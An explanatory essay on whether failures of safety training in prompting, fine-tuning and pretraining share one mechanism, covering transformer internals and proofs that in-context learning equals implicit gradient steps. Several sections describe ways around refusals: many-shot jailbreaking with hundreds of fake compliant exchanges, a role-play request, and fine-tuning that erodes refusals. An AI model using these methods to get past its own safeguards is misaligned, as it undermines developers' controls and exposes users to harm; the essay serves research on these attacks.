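# Do failures in prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining share a common mechanism?

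## Prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining, and the claim that they fail alike

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers who release one as an assistant usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training can fail in several ways. A user may find a prompt that gets the model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Someone who trains the model further may erode its refusals, on purpose or by accident. Safety training may also suppress, without removing, behaviors the model learned in pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase of its training.

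Most research treats failures in prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining as separate problems, but a more ambitious view holds that they are one problem. On this view, a model with examples in its prompt behaves as if it had been briefly trained on them, so bad prompting, bad fine-tuning and bad pretraining differ mainly in how long they take. The idea has mathematical support, but whether it is true depends a good deal on what "one problem" means and on what a prompt and a training run each do to the model.

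### From a text to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024):

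$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k\mid t_{<k})$$

Here $t_k$ is the $k$-th of the text's $n$ tokens, and $t_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take the logarithm and flip the sign. The result, called the negative log-likelihood, is lower for likelier responses. It is 0.05 for a response with probability 0.95, about 2.1 for probability 0.12, and 13.8 for one in a million. It is useful in safety work because it can show that an attack is making a harmful response more likely while that response is still far too rare to turn up in a sample (Anil, Durmus et al., *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024).

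Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Instella-MoE, an open model that Liu, Ranjan and colleagues document in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026)). The layers do not replace this vector. Each layer adds something to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original one and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers interact only through it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$:

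$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and then adds to the residual stream a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions:

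$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that determine what the head copies and in what form. An example early in a prompt can affect the answer to a question at the end only through attention, because every other part of the network processes each position separately.

Another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, which gives $g(hW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this formula as a memory, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern and the matching row of the second matrix is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. After the last layer, one more matrix converts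 the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next and change only in training. The vectors are its activations, which the model computes anew for each text and which depend on every token in it.

### What training changes

Training adjusts the weights, and the standard way to do it is gradient descent. The procedure measures the model's average error $L$ on some examples, works out the gradient $\nabla L$ (the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest), and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

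$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. When the error is the negative log-likelihood of some text, each step makes that text a little more probable. Real training runs add refinements, such as averaging recent gradients, but the principle is the same.

Developers run gradient descent in stages, and the stages differ in what counts as an error. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Instella-MoE trained this way on 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and scientific writing. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, which is different from answering questions.

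The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, still uses negative log-likelihood as the error, but the texts are now requests paired with good responses, about 2.9 million of them for Instella-MoE. Often only the response counts towards the error, as in the OLMo 2 training run that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Its most popular form, direct preference optimisation, raises the likelihood of the better response relative to the worse one. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that another term in the formula discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy. Liu and colleagues used 150,000 pairs, each with one response from a model with 32 billion weights and one from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion.

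In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt instead of copying a given one, and the update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a separate network that learns from ranked comparisons to predict what people prefer. Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning used 29,800 prompts, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each.

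"Fine-tuning" on its own means any further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety training combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to make refusal the likely response to a harmful request.

All the later stages are small compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that AI2's Olmo 3 models were trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in everything after the base model, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The gap in training time is narrower, partly because the Olmo 3 team ran each later stage several times to find good settings. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for the rest. The update steps can also be far smaller in later stages. Instella-MoE's peak learning rate in preference optimisation was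 one five-thousandth of its peak rate in pretraining.

### What a prompt changes

A prompt does not change a model's weights. Its tokens produce activations in each layer, and through attention these affect the activations at the point where the response begins. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will translate the fourth word into French without being asked. Researchers call this in-context learning: a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example consists of a request and a response, and is called a demonstration or "shot".

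The change lasts as long as the text that caused it stays in the context window, the text the model can process at once. A new conversation starts from the same weights as the old one, and nothing carries over unless the application copies the earlier text into the new prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the work by Anil and colleagues, puts context windows at around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and at a million or more for some models a year later. This growth made prompts with hundreds of demonstrations possible.

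The table compares the stages. The training amounts are from Instella-MoE, and the prompting amount is the range that Anil and colleagues explored.

| Stage | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Typical amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weights | Until further training alters it | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights | Until further training alters it | About 2.9 million examples |
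| Preference optimisation | Weights | Until further training alters it | 150,000 pairs of responses |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Until further training alters it | 29,800 prompts, with many responses to each |
| Prompting | Activations | While the text stays in the context window | From one demonstration to several hundred, up to about 70,000 tokens |

### Three ways around a refusal

Suppose an online bookshop runs an assistant whose only safety training is to refuse to say who committed the murder in a detective novel.

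A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. If a customer asks the bookshop's assistant to write the murderer's letter to his lawyer and gets a signed letter back, the customer has jailbroken the assistant without giving it any demonstrations.

Many-shot jailbreaking does use demonstrations, and many of them. The customer's prompt opens with two hundred invented exchanges, each showing an assistant giving away the ending of another novel, and the real question comes last. Anil and colleagues tested harmful requests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and found that five demonstrations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

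A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights. The term covers any further training that removes or weakens a model's refusals, intentionally or not. The bookshop might fine-tune its assistant on five hundred catalogue entries that each summarise a whole plot, including the ending, so that it writes better entries. If the assistant then names the murderer to anyone who asks, the training counts as a fine-tuning attack.

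Pretraining underlies all of this. The assistant can name the murderer only because it was pretrained on reviews, forums and encyclopaedias that name the murderer, and in that material a question about the ending is usually followed by an answer that reveals it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a single mechanism goes as follows.

1. A model that reads examples in its prompt behaves as if it had taken gradient steps on them.
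2. Jailbreaks work by conditioning the model on such examples.
3. Fine-tuning attacks are gradient steps on similar examples.
4. Pretraining is gradient descent as well.

Therefore failures in prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining are one process at three timescales.

The clearest recent defence of the first three premises comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They ask what would happen if an attacker took the $N$ harmful demonstrations from a many-shot prompt and trained on them. The answer is the gradient descent formula again, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate, $\tilde{x}_i$ as a harmful request and $\tilde{y}_i$ as a compliant response:

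$$\theta_{\text{harm}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i)$$

Chen and colleagues then argue that placing the same demonstrations in the prompt shifts the activations in the same direction as this training would. They call many-shot jailbreaking "implicit malicious fine-tuning" and describe the effect as ephemeral, since it disappears with the prompt.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which has a weak and a strong version. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes them. The weak version says that for a given task there exist some transformer weights with which in-context learning amounts to gradient descent. The strong version says this of whatever weights ordinary pretraining produces, and of any well-defined task. Jailbreaks work on ordinary commercial models, so the argument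 needs something close to the strong version, or at least the strong version restricted to the task of answering harmful requests. The mathematical proofs mostly concern the weak version, and work by rewriting the effect of a prompt as a change of weights. Chen and colleagues do not prove the strong version either. They rely on earlier theoretical work for the claim that reading demonstrations amounts to a gradient step, and calculate where such a step would move the activations.

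Premise 2 holds for many-shot jailbreaking because the attack is built from examples, and Anthropic says in its summary that the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. But the murderer's letter contained no examples, and many real jailbreaks don't either. For those, either the premise is false or "examples" has to mean any text that makes compliance more likely, which makes the premise not very informative.

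Premise 3 is true in that fine-tuning attacks consist of gradient steps, but the bookshop's catalogue casts doubt on whether those steps are "on similar examples". *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) measures how far the gradient from a set of training examples points along or against a model's "safety direction", and finds that for a safety-trained model the gradient points against it whether the examples are harmful or harmless. If harmless examples can also remove refusals, then resemblance to a harmful demonstration cannot fully explain why fine-tuning removes them.

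Nobody disputes premise 4, but it supports the conclusion least. Gradient descent also trains models to refuse, and it would teach them chess notation just as readily. If two processes shared a mechanism merely because both use gradient descent, safety training and the attack that undoes it would share one too. The argument needs a more specific premise, such as that bad prompts, bad fine-tuning and bad pretraining data all change the same internal quantity in the same direction.

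The conclusion also uses "timescales" to mean both how long a process takes and how long its effect lasts. A ten-minute fine-tuning run changes the model for as long as anyone uses it, while a ten-hour conversation leaves the model unchanged, because fine-tuning alters the weights and prompting alters only the context.

### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

The claim that a prompt and a training run work by the same mechanism can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

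The most modest claim is a behavioural match: the two interventions change the model's outputs in the same way, or their effects follow the same quantitative law. Testing this means comparing outputs, preferably over many queries and several amounts of data, because two interventions can easily agree on a single query. Anil and colleagues offer evidence of this type. As the number of demonstrations grows, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response falls according to a power law, and performance on harmless tasks improves along the same kind of curve. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms.

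A formal equivalence is a mathematical claim that the effect of one intervention can be rewritten as the effect of another. The evidence for it is a proof, and the claim applies only under the proof's conditions and to the inputs it covers. By Shen and colleagues' strict standard, a training procedure is equivalent to in-context learning only if the model gives the same output for every query in the task whether it has the demonstrations in its prompt or has been trained on them. A looser kind of equivalence allows a different weight change for each query. Such a change, called an implicit weight update, would have the same effect on that query as a given context has.

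Two interventions overlap causally if they work through the same internal parts of the model, and the only way to find out is to change those parts and observe the effect. One standard method is the interchange intervention, which *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses throughout. The experimenter runs the model on one text, saves the activations of a few chosen components, inserts them into a run on a different text, and checks whether the output becomes the one that the first text calls for. For attacks on refusal, an experimenter would look for a component that restores refusals when its activations are reset to their normal values during a many-shot jailbreak, and would then apply the same repair to a model that had undergone a fine-tuning attack. The experiment needs a control because every output passes through the final layer, so any two interventions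 overlap if the "part" is defined broadly enough.

A behavioural match does not imply causal overlap, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and inspect the result, while others count and look for duplicates. From six procedures they generated 600 models, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so the models give nearly the same answers. Their internal representations are much less alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means indistinguishable, the four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

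He and colleagues find the same thing in networks that nobody built by hand. They examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. Two of the models perform the same task with 99 and 97 per cent accuracy, yet one needs a single attention head to carry the answer and the other needs five. He and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which a looped network and a simple chain have identical output probabilities at a certain delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

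The same doubt applies to shared power laws. Anil and colleagues used a simplified model of attention to try to explain the power laws they observed, and found two distinct mechanisms that would each produce such a curve.

There is direct evidence on prompting and fine-tuning too, though not on attacks. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared models that answered the same questions after seeing demonstrations with models that had been fine-tuned. The two methods often bring similar gains, but the models' activations had "very different internal structures". Demonstrations organised the activations by subject matter in the first half of the network, while fine-tuning separated the possible answers more sharply in the second half. This result makes it unsafe to infer a common mechanism from similar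 performance. However, Doimo and colleagues did not swap or remove components, so a shared component might still determine the answer in both cases.

Another reason formal equivalence doesn't imply causal overlap is that a correct rewriting need not describe anything the model does. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that the output of a transformer block with a context equals the output of the same block without the context but with altered MLP weights. They note that the computation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". They also note that one can present any sequence of additive weight changes as gradient descent if one can choose the error it descends, so the gradient descent form by itself carries little information.

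Causal evidence can also mislead. When He and colleagues used 100 prompts to estimate which attention heads carry a task, the estimates supported false claims 38 per cent of the time in cases close to the threshold. Still, only causal evidence bears directly on whether one repair would fix several failures, which is the main practical reason to care about a shared mechanism. It also bears on a repair's side effects. Anil and colleagues warn that if many-shot jailbreaking runs on the same circuits as useful in-context learning, it may be hard to block the jailbreaking without damaging the learning.

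### A refusal in numbers

A small invented case keeps the three meanings apart. Let a single number, the log-odds of refusal, decide whether the bookshop's assistant refuses a certain question. Log-odds $z$ correspond to a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the assistant starts at $z=3$, so it refuses with probability 0.95. A customer now supplies a prompt full of demonstrations, and they subtract 5. The log-odds fall to −2 and the probability of refusal to 0.12.

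In a second copy of the assistant, somebody changes the weights instead. Suppose one weight holds $z$, the log-odds of refusal, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 trains this copy to comply. The gradient equals the current probability of refusal, so the first step lowers $z$ from 3 to about 2.05, the second lowers it to 1.16, and the steps shrink as refusal becomes rarer. After twelve steps $z$ is just below −2. If we round the total change to −5, this copy also refuses with probability 0.12.

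On this question the two assistants behave identically. Both customers then ask again in a new conversation. The first assistant returns to 0.95, because the demonstrations are gone and its weights never changed, while the second stays at 0.12.

The demonstrations are also formally equivalent to a weight update here, since their effect on this question is exactly that of an implicit update of −5. But suppose the assistant also refuses a question about a romance with log-odds 3, and the demonstrations fit that question less well and subtract only 1. The refusal probability is then 0.88 and the implicit update is −1. The implicit update therefore depends on the question, while the retrained copy has one altered weight that subtracts 5 from both.

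Asking about causal overlap requires looking at the parts that make up the number. Suppose the original 3 is the sum of 4 from recognising that the question asks for a spoiler and −1 from a tendency to continue whatever pattern the text has set. Suppose also that the demonstrations lower the second part from −1 to −6, while the retraining lowers the first from 4 to −1. Both totals are then −2, so comparing answers to this question can't distinguish the two cases. If an experimenter resets the recognition part to 4, the retrained assistant returns to 0.95, but the prompted one stays at 0.12 because its recognition part was already 4. If the demonstrations had lowered recognition as the retraining did, the same reset would have restored both.

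## How reading examples can equal a step of gradient descent

The argument's first premise is that a model with examples in its prompt behaves as if it had taken gradient steps on them. This is exactly true in one simple setting, and the proof takes only a few lines. The task is linear regression, which means finding weights $W$ such that $Wx$ is close to $y$ for given pairs $(x,y)$, and the network is a single attention layer with one of its usual operations removed. Later work has extended the result towards real language models, but with each extension the update looks less like something a model has learned.

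### One attention layer, one gradient step

The result is due to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They start from an ordinary linear model with weights $W_0$ and $N$ training pairs, and measure its error as half the mean squared difference between prediction and label:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

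$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

(Vectors are columns here, and $x^\top$ is the same vector written as a row.) Now take a new input $x_q$, the query, and ask how much this step changes the prediction for it. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $x_q$ gives

$$\Delta W\,x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

Each example contributes its error, $y_i-W_0x_i$, multiplied by $x_i^\top x_q$, a number that is large when the example's input points the same way as the query. An attention head computes nearly the same thing. The main difference is that a standard head passes its scores through the softmax before using them as weights. Von Oswald and colleagues leave out the softmax and use the raw scores, which gives linear self-attention.

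It remains to choose the layer's matrices. Each example is one token, with $x_i$ stacked on top of $y_i$, and the query token holds $x_q$ and a slot for the answer. The matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The key and query matrices, $W_K$ and $W_Q$, keep the $x$ part of a token and discard the rest, so the score is $x_i^\top x_q$. The value matrix $W_V$ turns an example into $W_0x_i-y_i$, its error with the sign reversed, and the projection $P$ multiplies the result by $\eta/N$. The layer therefore adds $-\Delta W\,x_q$ to the answer slot. If the slot starts at $-W_0x_q$, it ends at $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$, and flipping the sign gives exactly the prediction of a linear model after one step of training. The attention layer's own weights have not changed. They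 contain the starting point $W_0$ and the learning rate, while $\Delta W$ appears only in the activations, as a sum over the prompt.

The same layer also replaces each example's label $y_i$ with $y_i-\Delta W\,x_i$. A second layer with the same matrices then computes the linear model's errors after the first step, so it performs the second step. $K$ such layers perform $K$ steps.

### The same step in numbers

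Take two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the error at 0 is

$$\tfrac12\big[(0-2)\cdot 1+(0-4)\cdot 2\big]=-5$$

so the new weight is $0-0.1\times(-5)=0.5$, and the prediction at $x=3$ is 1.5. The examples suggest that $y=2x$, which would make the right answer 6, so this one small step goes a quarter of the way.

The attention layer gets there without computing a weight. Its scores for the two examples are $1\times3=3$ and $2\times3=6$. Because the starting weight is 0, the errors are just the labels, 2 and 4, and the sum is

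$$\tfrac{0.1}{2}\,(2\times3+4\times6)=0.05\times30=1.5$$

The layer also changes the labels to 1.5 and 3. A second layer adds $0.05\times(1.5\times3+3\times6)=1.125$, for a total of 2.625. A second step of gradient descent has a gradient of −3.75 and moves the weight to 0.875, which also gives $0.875\times3=2.625$.

If the query is $x=6$ instead, one layer gives 3, which is $0.5\times6$. The single number 0.5 describes what this prompt does to every query. The results closer to real language models don't have this strong property.

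### When gradient descent is the best a layer can do

Training might not find suitable weights even though they exist, so von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs, and never repeated a task. After a correction for scale, the matrices of a trained single layer matched the construction, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same error as both. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer did as badly as one gradient step with a fixed learning rate. This is stronger evidence than the layer's good results within the training range, because many regression methods would do well there but few would fail in the same way on larger inputs.

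Networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step. Von Oswald and colleagues still saw agreement, though it was weaker, in networks with the softmax and layer normalisation (a rescaling of activations that standard transformers use). When each input and its label arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because its first layer was used to copy each label next to its input.

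Two groups then proved which weights are optimal, meaning that they give the lowest average error over all the training tasks. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that every component of the inputs is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and that the labels are a random linear function of the inputs plus noise. Under these conditions every optimal single layer of linear attention outputs

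$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$$

for one particular positive $\eta$. This is one gradient step from a starting weight of zero, with the division by the number of examples absorbed into $\eta$. They note that concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues proves that an idealised form of gradient descent does reach the optimum.

The best possible predictor for these tasks is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and one layer of linear attention can't do that. Training pushes the layer as close to ridge regression as its structure allows, which is one gradient step. The theorem therefore doesn't show that networks generally learn gradient descent, since training would push a more capable network toward a better method. Mahankali and colleagues also show that when the labels come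 from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, the optimal layer still takes a single gradient step on linear regression, even though a linear model fits those labels poorly.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, study noiseless labels and allow the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The optimal layer then takes a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. For $n$ examples and a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the step size is

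$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the directions. The more the inputs vary in a direction, the smaller the step.

For two examples with a single standard normal input, this comes to $1/(1.5+0.5)=0.5$. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight from 0 to 2.5 and predicts 7.5 at $x=3$, well past the correct 6. Inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than two draws from that distribution usually are, so they need a smaller step. The layer's learning rate is a compromise across all the tasks in its training, and the layer can't adjust that rate to the prompt.

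The theorems become weaker as layers are added. Ahn and colleagues prove that $L$ layers whose matrices have zeros in the right places carry out exactly $L$ preconditioned steps. For two layers, they prove that such weights are optimal among networks whose matrices are symmetric and have this pattern of zeros. For more layers, they prove only that certain weights of this kind are critical points, where the gradient of the training error is zero but the error is not necessarily at its lowest. Their three-layer experiments found errors close to zero at these points, which suggests that they may be optimal.

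These results apply only to networks trained on regression problems. In Shen and colleagues' terms, the construction supports the weak version of the first premise, that some transformer weights make in-context learning a form of gradient descent. The optimality theorems show that training can produce such weights if it uses the right tasks.

### The dual form, and what the softmax does to it

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, tried to carry the idea over to GPT models, which are ordinary transformers trained on text. Their starting point is an old identity. Suppose gradient descent has trained a linear layer on inputs $x'_1, x'_2, \dots$ The total change in its weights is a sum of products $e_i\,x_i'^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ multiplied by minus the learning rate. The output for a new input $x$ is therefore

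$$(W_0+\Delta W)x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x)$$

The right-hand side is the untrained layer plus linear attention over the training examples. This is the "dual form" of gradient descent, which gets the same result by keeping the examples and attending to them instead of storing what was learned in the weights.

Dai and colleagues read the identity from right to left. When a prompt contains demonstrations and then a question, an attention head near the end attends to the tokens of both. Without the softmax, its output splits into two parts:

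$$\text{head}(q)\approx(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top$$

Here $q$ is the head's query vector at the current position, and $x'_i$ is now the activation at the $i$-th demonstration token. The matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ contains the contribution of the question's own tokens (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, or answering without demonstrations). The demonstrations thus act like a change to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. They also tested this description by comparing prompted and fine-tuned GPT models.

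But when we read the identity backwards, from attention to gradient descent, nothing guarantees that adding $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ makes the model better at anything. In gradient descent, $e_i$ is an error signal, computed from a chosen loss and the gap between a prediction and a label. The term that takes its place in attention, $W_Vx'_i$, is whatever the model's value matrix produces, and no loss has been specified. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix does compute an error, $W_0x_i-y_i$. Whether the value matrices of a trained GPT compute anything similar is an empirical question.

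Removing the softmax "for ease of qualitative analysis" also hides an important difference between attention and a linear model. The small example shows this if we restore the softmax, use the labels 2 and 4 as values and drop the learning rate. At $x=3$ the scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is 3.9. At $x=6$ the scores are 6 and 12, nearly all the weight goes to the second example, and the output is 4.0. A linear model would need a weight of 1.30 to give the first answer and 0.67 to give the second, so no single weight works for both queries, as 0.5 did with linear attention. The softmax weights must also add up to one, so every demonstration takes some attention away from the question's own tokens, which changes the part that Dai and colleagues treat as fixed. They concede in their limitations section that standard attention may work in a more complex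 way.

### Any context as a rank-1 change

Dherin and colleagues keep the softmax by placing the implicit update somewhere else: in the MLP that follows the attention layer. Their theorem concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer and an MLP in sequence. In its simplest form it reads

$$T_W(C,x)=T_{W+\Delta W}(x),\qquad \Delta W=\frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

The symbols are as follows.

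- $x$ is the query token, and $C$ is the context, meaning all the text before it.
- $W$ is the first weight matrix of the MLP.
- $T_W(C,x)$ is the block's output at the query token when the context is present, and $T_W(x)$ is its output when the context is absent.
- $A(C,x)$ and $A(x)$ are the outputs of the attention layer at the same token, with and without the context.
- $\delta A=A(C,x)-A(x)$ is the difference that the context makes to the attention output.
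- $\|A(x)\|^2$ is the squared length of $A(x)$, which must not be zero.

The proof is a substitution. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ produces $A(x)^\top A(x)$ in the numerator, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\,\delta A$. Therefore

$$(W+\Delta W)A(x)=WA(x)+W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)=WA(C,x)$$

Given the attention output without the context, the altered matrix produces exactly what the original matrix would produce with the context, so the rest of the MLP gives the same result. The change to the matrix has rank 1 because it is the product of one column and one row, so its effect depends only on the input's component along a single direction.

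Suppose the MLP has one unit with weights $(1,1)$, and the context moves the attention output from $(1,2)$ to $(3,1)$. The unit's input rises from 3 to 4. The formula gives $\delta A=(2,-1)$, $W\,\delta A=1$ and $\|A(x)\|^2=5$, so $\Delta W=(0.2,\,0.4)$. With weights $(1.2,\,1.4)$ and no context, the unit's input is $1.2\times1+1.4\times2=4$, the same as with the original weights and the context.

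The theorem is general because it assumes little. The context need not consist of examples, the attention layer could be a recurrent network, and the model need not be trained. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights and a prompt of random characters, where no one would say that learning takes place. Whatever distinguishes a useful prompt from a useless one must therefore lie in the value of $\delta A$, which depends on the model and which the theorem does not specify.

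In a standard transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so changing $W$ isn't enough. Dherin and colleagues show that one must also add the vector $\delta A$ to the bias, the constant vector that the MLP's last layer adds to its output. This amounts to adding $\delta A$ to the model's activations.

### From a toy block to a language model

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers they had trained to do linear regression in context. Removing the examples and changing the weights gave the same error as leaving the examples in, as the algebra requires.

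A more informative experiment compared the implicit update $\Delta W$ with real fine-tuning. It fine-tuned only the matrix $W$ of a one-block model, one example at a time, on a linear function the model had not seen before, and computed $\Delta W$ for the same examples in the same order. Averaged over 100 trials, the error on a test query fell along similar but not identical curves under the two procedures. Each additional example also changed $\Delta W$ less than the one before, as one would expect if a learning process were converging.

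This match is behavioural and not very hard to achieve. The functions had two inputs and no noise, so two examples are generally enough to determine the answer, and any competent learner's error would fall quickly. The shrinking updates also have a simpler explanation, since an average over many tokens moves less with each new token.

The first version of the theorem covered a single block and the last token only. In December 2025 Innocenti and Achour, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position in the text, to blocks at any depth, and to the arrangement of residual connections and layer normalisation that is now standard. The formula keeps its form. If $g$ is the full input to the MLP with the context and $f$ the input without it, the change is

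$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)f^\top}{\|f\|^2}$$

They confirmed it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression, and named language models as the next thing to try.

The original proof needs biases, which many current language models lack. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) found other parameters that can replace them and proved the equivalence for several model designs, including those behind Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token, they removed the prompt and everything the model had written so far, and changed the weights instead. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. In the less precise 16-bit format that models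 normally run in, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the update restored it to 100 per cent.

So the equivalence holds in real language models, to within rounding. But it supports the claim that prompting and fine-tuning fail alike only if these weight changes resemble the ones that fine-tuning makes, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

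### A different update for every query

Fine-tuning makes one change for all queries, but the implicit update varies from query to query because both $A(x)$ and $\delta A$ in the formula depend on the query. In the example with one unit, the update $(0.2,\,0.4)$ reproduces the effect of the context on a query whose attention output is $(1,2)$. For another query, whose attention output without the context is $(2,-1)$, the same update contributes $0.4-0.4=0$. The prompt would probably affect this query too, but reproducing that effect would take a different update.

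Even for one query, the update is not unique. Adding $(1,0)$ to the unit's weights instead of $(0.2,\,0.4)$ also raises its input from 3 to 4 for the first query, but it adds 2 to the input for the second query, where the original update adds nothing. The formula gives the smallest change that works, and in their revised version Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the only one of that size. Choosing the smallest change is a reasonable convention, not a fact about the model. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory changes to the final layer alone could absorb the whole context. The equivalence therefore can't show where in the network a prompt has its effect, which one would need to know to compare a jailbreak with a fine-tuning attack.

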